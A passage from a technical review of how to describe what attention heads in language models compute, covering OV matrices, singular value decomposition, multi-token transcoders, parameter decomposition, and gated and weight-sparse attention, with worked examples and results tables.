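| No more coherent | No greater | The top units are products of the scoring method, and the evidence supports only whole heads |
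| More coherent | No greater | The writing vectors line up with groups of words, but the answer doesn't depend on a few of them |
| No more coherent | Greater | A few coordinates carry much of the output without a readable meaning, as outliers do in the residual stream |

In the last case, if removing the same few units also lowers the probability of the unrelated answers, the units probably serve the head in general and don't hold knowledge about one subject.

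The size of the difference also matters. If the value coordinates resemble those of the residual stream, the trained units will score consistently but only slightly above the baseline, and a fitted rotation will easily outperform them. Single units would then carry some information, but a list of the top 200 would describe a head poorly. Even a large difference wouldn't show whether a unit stores a fact or only carries it.

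Researchers could look for the cause of any difference by repeating the control at several points during training, as de Varda and colleagues did for the residual stream, or by comparing models trained with Adam and with gradient descent. If Adam is responsible, the advantage of the trained coordinates should grow during training with Adam and be absent in models trained with gradient descent.

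## Choosing other units: whole matrices, singular directions and learned features

Researchers who don't want to rely on the trained value coordinates have several other ways to describe what a head does. The simplest is to keep the head whole and measure its OV matrix, which is the same in all coordinates. Singular value decomposition splits the OV matrix by a fixed mathematical rule. Multi-token transcoders, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition learn their units by training, and these units can extend over several heads. (Weight-sparse models, which the next section covers, change how the model itself learns.)

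### The whole OV matrix

The token tables described earlier don't depend on a head's coordinates. Elhelo and Geva mention a variant that passes each token's starting vector through the model's first feed-forward layer before the head reads it. This makes the input more realistic, because in a normal run that layer has already added to the stream. But it also makes it harder to tell what the head stores, since the result may come from the feed-forward layer instead.

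Bento's score $\rho$, which predicts induction heads from the weights alone, doesn't depend on coordinates either. If $\rho$ is zero, the head's attention scores can't depend on how far apart two tokens are, at least for the distances included in the average. But $\rho$ measures capacity, so a head with a high $\rho$ may still ignore position on a particular text.

Bento tested one practical use of the score with YaRN, a method that lets a model process longer texts. YaRN changes the rotary encoding of every head, which harms the model's predictions. On short texts, the unmodified Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 7.63. Changing every head raised it to 19.37, while changing only the half with the highest $\rho$ raised it to 12.92, so the harm was smaller but still large. Bento suggests adding the singular values of the OV matrix, which would also cover what a head writes, and other measures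 that don't depend on coordinates, but reports no results for them.

Other measures of this kind describe how heads work together. A later head can read what an earlier one wrote, and Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for the strength of such a link:

$$\frac{\lVert W' W \rVert}{\lVert W' \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}.$$

Here $W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, $W'$ is the later head's OV or query-key matrix, and the double bars denote size, as before. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strongly stretched directions can dominate this score. Their alternative compares the set of all vectors the earlier head can write with the set of all directions the later head can read, ignoring the strength of each direction, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets.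 In GPT-2 Small the result lies between 0, for sets with nothing in common, and 64, for identical ones. Two random sets would score about 64 × 64 / 768 = 5.3. A change of coordinates inside a head doesn't affect the score, because it doesn't change which vectors belong to these sets.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both scores on heads whose roles were already known from indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the right name. The 20 strongest links by the new score were concentrated among heads with known roles, while many of the strongest links by the old score joined heads with no known role. The two scores agree on most pairs of heads but not on the strongest ones. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, their rank correlation was between −0.25 and 0.19. A weakness of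 the new score is that it gives a direction that a head hardly uses as much weight as one that carries most of the head's output.

All head-level measures share another problem, because one head can do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for finding out whether a head does. Most studies look at a head on prompts for one task, whereas this tool displays its attention on a broad sample of text. It also shows which features drive the attention and the output, and in Anthropic's internal version users can type in new sentences to test a guess.

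Earlier work had found a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to work out the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, the same head also attended from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the tokenizer splits in two, and between the pieces of long words such as "interpret" and "ability". Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. The outputs are stream vectors, so their clustering doesn't depend on the head's coordinates. But when the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that hadn't shown up in the attention patterns or the features.

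Typed-in sentences were more useful for a head in the middle layers that attends between places and people. The team generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern.

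Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several behaviours without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each behaviour in its own directions, and later layers can tell them apart. A feed-forward neuron writes in a single direction, so if it responds to several things, other neurons have to resolve the ambiguity. Splitting a head's output into suitable directions might therefore recover its separate behaviours.

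### Singular directions

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For an OV matrix,

$$W_O W_V = \sum_k \sigma_k\,\mathbf{u}_k\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{v}_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors $\mathbf{u}_k$, which also have length one. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and run from largest to smallest. Each piece has the form of a value-output unit, with $\mathbf{v}_k$ as its reading vector and $\sigma_k\mathbf{u}_k$ as its writing vector. All versions of a head have the same OV matrix, so they have the same decomposition.

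For example, take a head with two units. One reads (2, 1) and writes "Paris", and the other reads (1, 2) and writes "Rome". Its OV matrix splits as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece reads and writes along (0.71, 0.71), so it responds to the sum of the two input entries and promotes both cities, with a strength of 3. The second reads and writes along (0.71, −0.71), so it responds to the difference between the entries and promotes "Paris" over "Rome", with a strength of 1. The reading and writing directions coincide here only because the matrix is symmetric. The decomposition has replaced "Paris" and "Rome" with "both cities" and "Paris rather than Rome". It is unique because it picks the strongest perpendicular directions, but that rule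 is unrelated to meaning.

In 2022, researchers began to read the singular directions of GPT-2's OV matrices as word lists. Many of the lists had clear themes. One head in GPT-2 Medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The list for the first direction usually contained only very common words, and themes were rarer in the early layers. Random matrices gave no themes. This was a better check than the one on value-output units, which had no baseline. A stricter check would have compared the singular directions with other directions that the same head can write, because a head that deals with media may produce media words in almost any direction.

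Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how much GPT-2 Small depends on each singular direction. They decomposed the OV and query-key matrices of every head, along with the feed-forward matrices, and gave each direction a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the direction worked normally, and at 0 it received its input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. For the query-key matrices, lower numbers instead scaled the direction down. They trained these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while setting as many as possible to zero.

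| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy, reduced model | Accuracy, full model | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Predicting a larger number | 95% | not applicable | not applicable | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The reduced model worked well for pronouns and badly for numbers. Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 of layer 9, which is important for the name task. Its 7th singular direction separated names (average activation +3.5) from action words such as "went" (−4.4). The 28th activated on names wherever they appeared, often more strongly at the first mention, and the 1st activated almost only on the first token of the text. Changing the activation of a "he" or "she" direction flipped the predicted pronoun every time.

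The singular directions that training selected reproduced the model's behaviour better than the largest ones did, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance. But the baselines in this comparison also came from singular value decomposition, so the experiment doesn't show that singular directions describe a head better than its trained value coordinates or rotated versions of them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match meaningful steps in the computation.

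*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies singular directions in ten models, from BERT to models with around 30 billion parameters. It measures how much information a word carries by how far the word moves the model's answers to 150 questions from the average answer. Specific words such as "Newton" scored higher than vague ones such as "he". Words with high scores had larger dot products with the OV matrices' reading directions, so heads write more strongly when they attend to informative words. This is a general role for the reading directions, and it doesn't show that any one of them stands for a single concept.

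In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated why singular directions would line up with features. They studied the query-key matrix $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, so their results concern where a head attends. They trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, and a head to attend from one token to another whenever the first contained a particular feature and the second contained another. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular directions matched these two features, and the other features had become perpendicular to them. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, 20 pairs of features aligned with 20 pairs of singular directions.

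Their main theorem covers a head that looks for one pair of features. If $\mathbf{x}_1$ is the feature it looks for in the query token, and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}$ over all the features that can appear there, then the singular direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}_1$. Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head looks for the first. Then

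$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular direction, scaled to length one, is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with the second feature is zero, so it detects the first feature without responding to the second. It differs from the first feature, so a word list made from it would be somewhat inaccurate. The singular direction and the feature coincide if the features are spread evenly in all directions, or if the feature that the head detects is perpendicular to all the others. In toy models with features about as unevenly spread as those of GPT-2, the average cosine between singular directions and features stayed above 0.75.

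In real models nobody knows the true features, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular directions match features, only a few of them should account for a head's attention to a given token. In the small model Pythia-160M, one to four singular directions typically accounted for the attention of heads involved in the name task, and the number fell during training. This concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular directions at random and kept the singular values, so the singular directions passed the kind of control that the previous section proposed for value-output units. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, which agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' result.

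The result may not hold for the OV matrix, which learns from a different signal. The toy experiment also gave each of its 20 pairs a different strength, from 26 down to 7, so the head's singular values were clearly different. This matters because singular directions are poorly determined when the values are nearly equal.

The Paris and Rome head from the earlier sections shows the difficulty. Both of its singular values are 1.41, so the rule doesn't determine which direction comes first, and any pair of perpendicular writing directions gives a valid decomposition. The original pair ("Paris" and "Rome") works, and so does the rotated pair ("Paris plus Rome" and "Paris minus Rome"). Tiny changes to the weights then determine which decomposition results.

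| OV matrix | Singular values | Writing directions |
|---|---|---|
| First row 1% larger: (1.01, 1.01), (1, −1) | 1.43 and 1.41 | "Paris" and "Rome" |
| First column 1% larger: (1.01, 1), (1.01, −1) | 1.43 and 1.41 | "Paris plus Rome" and "Paris minus Rome" |

Decomposing these two nearly identical heads gives different units, but the space that the two directions span together stays stable. It is therefore safer to group directions with similar singular values, and to check how far single directions move when the weights change slightly. In one GPT-2 Medium head from the 2022 work, nearly all the singular values were close to either zero or the same number, so this isn't a rare case.

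### Features that a second model learns

A head with 128 value coordinates has at most 128 singular directions. If it carries more kinds of information than that, or if several heads do one job together, decomposing heads one at a time can't find the right units. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents preliminary notes on Anthropic's attempts to learn such units. The team first trained a very wide attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate a layer of a real model. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but training was too difficult for the method to work well.

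The multi-token transcoder was more successful. It learns to predict an attention layer's output from the layer's input in three steps.

1. At each position $j$, an encoder computes an activation $a_f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ for every learned feature $f$, in the same way as a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature moves its activation to other positions with its own mixture of the real heads' attention weights. The share $\ell_{fh}$ of head $h$ in the mixture is fixed for each feature and can be negative.
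3. At the receiving position, each feature writes its own fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_f$.

The predicted output at position $i$ is therefore

$$\sum_f \Big(\sum_j \Big[\sum_h \ell_{fh}\,A^{h}_{ij}\Big]\,a_f(\mathbf{x}_j)\Big)\,\mathbf{d}_f .$$

This closely resembles the sum over value-output units, except that the reading step includes a non-linear activation, a feature can use several heads, and the number of features is not tied to the head's width. The activation function gives the learned features a privileged basis, which value coordinates lack. Training penalises activations so that only a few features are active at a time.

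Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear meanings. One attended to whatever was surprising in the text, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on the known induction heads. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. No single head can produce this pattern, because attention weights are never negative.

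**Superposition across heads.** To test whether features need several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one. At the same level of error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. They take this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads.

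The result counts against any unit that lies within one head, including value-output units and the singular directions of a single OV matrix. If four heads share a behaviour, each unit holds at most part of it, so removing one unit will understate how much the behaviour matters. But the evidence is indirect, because several heads that do the same thing separately would also make the single-head version use several features where one would do. A year later, Luger and colleagues still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

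The team also trained sparse autoencoders on the concatenated value vectors of all heads in a layer. They trained one on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both together, because these layers had the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The layers therefore seem to share some information, which is a further problem for units that belong to one head.

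These autoencoders depend less on the value coordinates than single units do. If a head's coordinates were rotated, rotating the autoencoder's vectors in the same way would give the same error and activations. But stretching the coordinates would matter, because training would then give more weight to errors in the stretched directions.

**How many dimensions a behaviour needs.** A head that has learned "keep … in mind" needs to move only one dimension, while a head that copies any word needs many. Jermyn and colleagues therefore expected to find two distinct kinds of feature. Each transcoder feature writes a single direction, so a behaviour that needs several should appear as several features with the same mixture of heads. They grouped the features by mixture and counted how many were in each group. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap separating two kinds, and the two-layer autoencoder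 gave the same result. A one-dimensional unit therefore suits some behaviours but splits others across several units, and whole heads would be too coarse for many of them.

Luger and colleagues found a head that may be hard to divide into smaller units. It helps Claude Haiku 3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it copies content more generally, when the model has marked that content as relevant. Its outputs formed one continuous cloud, without the clusters seen in the line-width head. They think it may have a single behaviour that needs many dimensions. Multi-token transcoders, autoencoders trained on attention outputs and a related method called Low-Rank Sparse Attention all learn features that write one direction each, so they would split such a behaviour among many features. Luger and colleagues guess that most attention features might need two to six dimensions.

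**What the method leaves out.** A transcoder copies its attention weights from the real model, so it can't explain why the model attends where it does. In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, the team turned to that question and chose not to use transcoders, because their errors added up from layer to layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead, and described each head by the features it connects. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ is a feature at the attended token and $\mathbf{v}_t$ a feature one layer later at the receiving token, head $h$ contributes to the link between them in proportion to

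$$A^{h}_{ij}\,\big(\mathbf{v}_t \cdot W^{h}_O W^{h}_V\,\mathbf{v}_s\big).$$

Only the OV matrix appears in this formula, so changing the head's coordinates doesn't affect the result. The same method splits attention scores into pairs of features.

On the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that moved the name to the final token attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys that these heads computed at "Sally", the model suggested other typical names for aunts. They had to remove it in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over from the ones they changed. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

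### Splitting the weight matrices themselves

Transcoders and autoencoders imitate a model's activity with a simpler substitute. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original matrices. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the company Goodfire, applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of "subcomponents", each with one reading vector and one writing vector, plus a small remainder:

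$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Each matrix covers all heads in a layer, so a single subcomponent of the value matrix can contribute to several heads.

Infinitely many sums of this kind are possible, and training chooses among them by removing subcomponents. For every token, a small network estimates how important each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates down. The model must also keep its predictions when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is partly or fully removed, and an adversarial algorithm searches for the combination that harms the predictions most.

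Braun and colleagues' method differs from ordinary ablation because it requires that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination without changing the answer. Suppose two pieces push an answer by +5 and −5. Removing both changes nothing, so if we only tested removing them together, both would seem unimportant. Removing only one changes the answer a lot, so the method must count both as important. Sums with many cancelling pieces therefore do badly in training. The scores of value-output units in Llama-7B had this kind of cancellation.

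The decomposition should also carry over when the coordinates inside a head change. Such a change would alter the side of a value subcomponent that faces the head and leave its reading vector in the stream as it was. Every version of the model with pieces removed would behave as before. (One minor training term, which keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small, does depend on the coordinates.)

In the whole model, about 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token. In the second attention layer, which Braun and colleagues studied most closely, the value matrix had 226 active subcomponents and the output matrix 97, compared with 768 value-output units. Some value subcomponents had clear roles. One responded to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to references to time, such as "December" and "2002".

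Most subcomponents had weights in several heads. The clearest test was of attention to the previous token, which researchers usually attribute to one specialised head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, produced this behaviour across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

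Braun and colleagues then tested whether the heads involved carried the same information by comparing the parts of the stream that the heads' OV matrices read. These overlapped about as much as random matrices do, or slightly less, an effect they describe as very weak. The heads seem to work together in attending to earlier positions but to bring different information forward, perhaps because one head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

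They also traced single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Part of the path runs through attention:

1. Feed-forward subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess" and write something that also occurs with female names.
2. A value subcomponent in the last layer reads this at "princess".
3. An output subcomponent writes it at "lost", where it raises the score of "her".

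Removing the output subcomponent changed the model's top prediction to "his". This path is an example of transport, in the sense used in the earlier section on stored facts.

Subcomponents like these resemble value-output units, but the value and output sides don't come in fixed pairs. By the algebra Braun and colleagues use for queries and keys, any value subcomponent can feed any output subcomponent. The dot product of their vectors inside each head sets the strength of the connection, and changing the head's internal coordinates doesn't alter this product.

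The same example shows how easily a small set of components can mislead. Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that matter for "her", with and without the opponent algorithm. The table gives the probability of "her" when they removed the other subcomponents in different ways.

| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed in the most damaging combination |
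|---|---|---|---|
| 150, found with the opponent | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6, found without it | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, but only if everything that promotes other words is removed too, so they aren't a complete explanation. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers identify a small set of important components by removing all the others at once. A small set of value-output units that reproduces an answer therefore isn't necessarily the set that the model uses.

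The decomposition is only approximately faithful. With subcomponents partly removed at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. Its predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 when the opponent searched for 20 steps, and by 40 when it searched for 320. Braun and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such an opponent isn't desirable, but they haven't settled how much resistance a faithful decomposition should have. The method also hasn't yet been shown to work on a model the size of Llama-7B, where the evidence for attention neurons comes from.

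## Gated and weight-sparse models, where value channels act more like neurons

An ordinary attention head has many equivalent sets of units because it applies no non-linear function between its value matrix and its output matrix. Some newer models add a non-linear function there, and some experimental models keep most of their weights at zero. Either change rules out most of the equivalent sets. In papers on these models, a channel is a single entry of the value vector, so each value-output unit has its own channel.

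### Gates on the value vector

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a model computes from the text and uses to scale another quantity. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained over 30 model variants to find out where in an attention layer a gate helps, and two positions worked best.

The first is after the head has averaged the value vectors. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the averaged vector, the head writes

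$$\mathbf{h}_i = W_O\big(\sigma(W_G\,\mathbf{x}_i)\odot\mathbf{z}_i\big),$$

where $W_G$ is a learned matrix with one row per channel, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $\mathbf{g}_k$ is row $k$ of $W_G$, the coefficient of unit $k$ becomes

$$\sigma(\mathbf{g}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_i)\,\sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{r}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_j).$$

With a gate for every channel, a head can strengthen one unit at a position while weakening another. Attention weights alone don't allow this because all of a head's channels share them. The gates are also mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116, so a typical unit contributed little at most positions.

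The second position is on the value vectors before the averaging, which gives the coefficient

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\sigma(\mathbf{g}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)\,(\mathbf{r}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_j).$$

With gating, each attended token contributes what a gated feed-forward neuron would compute from that token's vector, except with a sigmoid instead of Llama's SiLU. The head then averages these contributions.

At either position, the model can instead use a single gate per head, which multiplies all the head's channels by the same number.

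### Which rewritings a gate rules out

Suppose someone multiplies the value matrix by an invertible matrix $S$ and the output matrix by $S^{-1}$, as in the earlier proof, and may also choose new gates. Let $a_l$ be the old gate value of channel $l$ on some text, and $a'_k$ the new gate value of channel $k$. For a head that uses all its dimensions, the output stays the same only if

$$a'_k\,S_{kl} = S_{kl}\,a_l \qquad\text{for all } k \text{ and } l.$$

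Wherever $S_{kl}$ isn't zero, the new channel $k$ must therefore have the same gate value as the old channel $l$. If two old channels have different gate values on some text, no new channel can mix them. When every pair of old channels differs in this way, each row of $S$ has only one non-zero entry, so $S$ can only reorder and rescale the channels. The scaling factors can be negative, because the gate doesn't depend on the number it multiplies. For a head with 128 channels, $S$ then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

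With one gate per head, all the gate values in a head are equal, so every $S$ satisfies the condition and the head has as much freedom as one without a gate.

The table compares the output of the Paris and Rome head, whose coefficients were 1 and 0.5, before and after the 45-degree rotation, using the same gate values in both cases.

| Gates | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
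| None | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| One for the head, 0.9 | (0.9, 0.45) | (0.9, 0.45) |
| One per channel, 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9, 0.05) | (0.70, 0.65) |

To write (0.9, 0.05) on this text, the rotated head would need gate values of 0.63 and 1.7, and a sigmoid never exceeds 1.

Channel gates therefore remove the main objection to scoring single units, because the remaining changes don't affect the log-probability-increase score. The recording method from the second section still works, since the inputs to the output matrix already include the gates.

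### Most of the gain doesn't need channel gates

Qiu and colleagues ran their main comparison on models trained on 400 billion tokens. The models have 15 billion parameters and use about 2.5 billion of them for each token.

| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 |
| Gate after averaging, one per channel | 201 | 5.761 |
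| Gate after averaging, one per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Gate on the values, one per channel | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on the values, one per head | 0.2 | 5.808 |

One gate per head gives 0.234 of the 0.265 improvement, almost nine tenths, for less than a hundredth of the extra parameters. When the gates act on the values, one gate per head is slightly better than one per channel. The share varies with the measure and the model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the head gates after averaging gained 1.26 points and the channel gates 2.03. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, the head gates gave only 0.051 of a 0.133 improvement in perplexity, but they beat the channel gates on four of the six benchmarks.

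Qiu and colleagues explain the gains partly by the non-linear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices, which lets the head compute more. Two of their results fit this explanation poorly:

- A gate that applies one number to a whole head works equally well before or after the head's output matrix, since $W_O(a\,\mathbf{z}) = a\,W_O\mathbf{z}$. It makes the head's output depend non-linearly on the receiving token, but it adds nothing that treats channels differently.
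- They also tried multiplying every channel by a learned number that is the same for all texts. The output matrix could absorb these numbers, so this model can compute nothing that the original can't. Its perplexity still fell to 5.917, about two fifths of the full gain, so part of the benefit probably comes from easier training.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, gives a different account. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. Trained models typically put that weight on the first token and learn to make its value vector small, a pattern called an attention sink. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, compared with 4.8% with channel gates and 7.3% with head gates. A gate lets a head write almost nothing (abstention). If the gate depends on the attended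 token's value vector, it can also suppress values that are mostly interference (filtering).

Wang trained models with 10 million to 350 million parameters, using a separate mechanism for each effect. In the smallest models, almost all of the benefit came from abstention. At 350 million parameters, the abstention mechanism lowered the loss by 0.0103, and adding a filter lowered it by a further 0.0084 or 0.0089, depending on the type of filter. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the first has a standard error of 0.0084.

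Neither type of filter gives individual channels a special role. One multiplies a token's whole value vector by a number that depends on the vector's length, which rotations don't change. The other uses a learned direction in the value space, which can be rotated along with the values. Attention can therefore get much of the benefit of gating while its channels remain arbitrary. Model builders have little reason to prefer channel gates for performance alone, and head gates, which need less computation, don't help us read channels as neurons.

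Channel gates give a head definite units, but those units are not necessarily readable. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy and attention patterns, but not what single channels respond to. Their two models, one with channel gates and one with head gates, would be a good way to test whether gating makes units readable. If it does, the units in the channel-gated model should have clearer word lists than those in the head-gated model, and removing a few of them should have more specific effects. For the channel-gated model, the rotation control would have to apply the random rotation to the gated coefficients, just before the output matrix, because rotating the value coordinates themselves would change what the model does.

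### Which released models have definite channels

Released models differ in the kind of gate they use. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, uses one gate per head in its 196-billion-parameter model, as the StepFun Team (2026) reports in *Step 3.5 Flash*. In a 100-billion-parameter test model, head gates averaged 64.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 62.5 for a fixed sink token, a learned extra token that absorbs unwanted attention. Because each head gate scales all of a head's value channels together, the channels of Step 3.5 Flash are as arbitrary as those of an ungated model.

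OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has no explicit gate, but Wang points out that it gives each head a learned "sink logit". This is an extra score $b$ in the softmax that belongs to no token and contributes nothing to the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals a gate on the whole head. If $s_j$ are the head's scores for the real tokens, the gate is

$$\frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

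With $Z = 3$ and $b = 0$, for example, the head writes three quarters of what it would otherwise write. This factor is the same for all channels, so gpt-oss also keeps the full freedom to change their basis.

Motif 3, a model with 314 billion parameters, gates every channel (Motif Technologies, 2026, *Motif 3*). Each attention layer has 64 "signal" heads and 16 "noise" heads, and subtracts the noise heads' averages from the signal heads' averages to cancel attention to irrelevant text. Before the output matrix, the layer multiplies each of the 128 channels of every signal head by its own sigmoid gate, which makes 8,192 gates per token. A unit in Motif 3 therefore has a definite identity, although its coefficient is a gated difference between two averages. Several units share a reading vector because the 80 heads have only 16 sets of values.

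According to *TokenGate* (2026), every fourth layer of Qwen3.5-2B uses full attention, and a learned sigmoid gate multiplies that layer's output. In any model with such a gate, the shape of the gate's weight matrix determines whether the value channels are arbitrary. They are arbitrary if the gate has one output per head, but fixed up to order and scale if it has one output per channel.

### Applying the activation function directly to the values

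Yu and Zhou (2026), in *GatedV*, leave out the separate gate and apply SiLU to each entry of the value vector before the averaging, which adds no parameters. The coefficient becomes

$$c_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{r}_k\cdot\mathbf{x}_j),$$

which is an ordinary feed-forward neuron's coefficient at each attended token, averaged by the attention weights. The channels have even less freedom than with channel gates. Doubling a number before SiLU doesn't double the result, so rescaling changes the output and only reordering remains. With SiLU on its values, the Paris and Rome head writes (0.73, 0.48) in the original coordinates and (0.80, 0.40) in the rotated ones.

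Yu and Zhou trained pairs of models that had the same starting weights and training data and differed only in this step. Average perplexity fell from 59.1 to 57.9 at 2.33 million parameters and from 20.2 to 19.7 at 26.16 million, and it improved in all eight pairs. Shifting and rescaling the values to match the average and spread of SiLU's output didn't reproduce the gain, so the gain seems to depend on the shape of SiLU's curve. Both model sizes are tiny, and Yu and Zhou don't test whether the gain holds at larger ones.

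The same step already appears in a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where three of every four layers replace softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as a fixed-size memory matrix that each new token partly overwrites. Its update rule implies that a head still reads out a weighted sum of earlier value vectors, with one weight per token shared by all channels. The weights don't have to add up to one and can be negative. The derivation of value-output units therefore still holds, and because the layer applies SiLU to every value channel, these units have a definite identity.

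A theoretical result supports the same distinction. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention*, studied how many examples are needed to recover an attention layer's parameters from its inputs and outputs. For recovery with error $\epsilon$, this number grows like $\epsilon^{-4}$ if the layer applies a suitable non-linear function to its values, and exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$ if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that the examples come from a layer of the same form and that the number of heads is known. The non-linear function acts directly on the values, as in GatedV, not through a separately learned gate.

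| Design | Example | Changes to the channels that leave the output the same |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | Llama-7B | Any invertible matrix |
| One gate or sink logit per head | Step 3.5 Flash, gpt-oss | Any invertible matrix |
| One gate per channel | Motif 3 | Reordering and rescaling |
| SiLU on each channel | GatedV, the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reordering |

### Training with almost all weights at zero

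Weight sparsity goes further, because it also limits what each channel can read and write. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models similar to GPT-2 on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

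Leo Gao explains the motivation for weight sparsity in *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*. In a model with superposition, "interference weights" connect features only because the features' directions overlap. Forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to remove these interference weights.

Sparsity ties a head to particular channels because a rotation fills in the zeros. Suppose a head has 16 channels, the usual number in these models, and each row of its value matrix has four non-zero entries, with no two rows sharing a column. The matrix then has 64 non-zero entries. After a random rotation, every row mixes all 16 old rows and has 64 non-zero entries, for a total of 1,024. Going by the weights alone, the rotated head would compute the same thing, but the training procedure could never produce it. The models also set all but the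 largest quarter of the value entries to zero before the averaging. This step is non-linear and acts on single channels, so a rotation would change the output as well.

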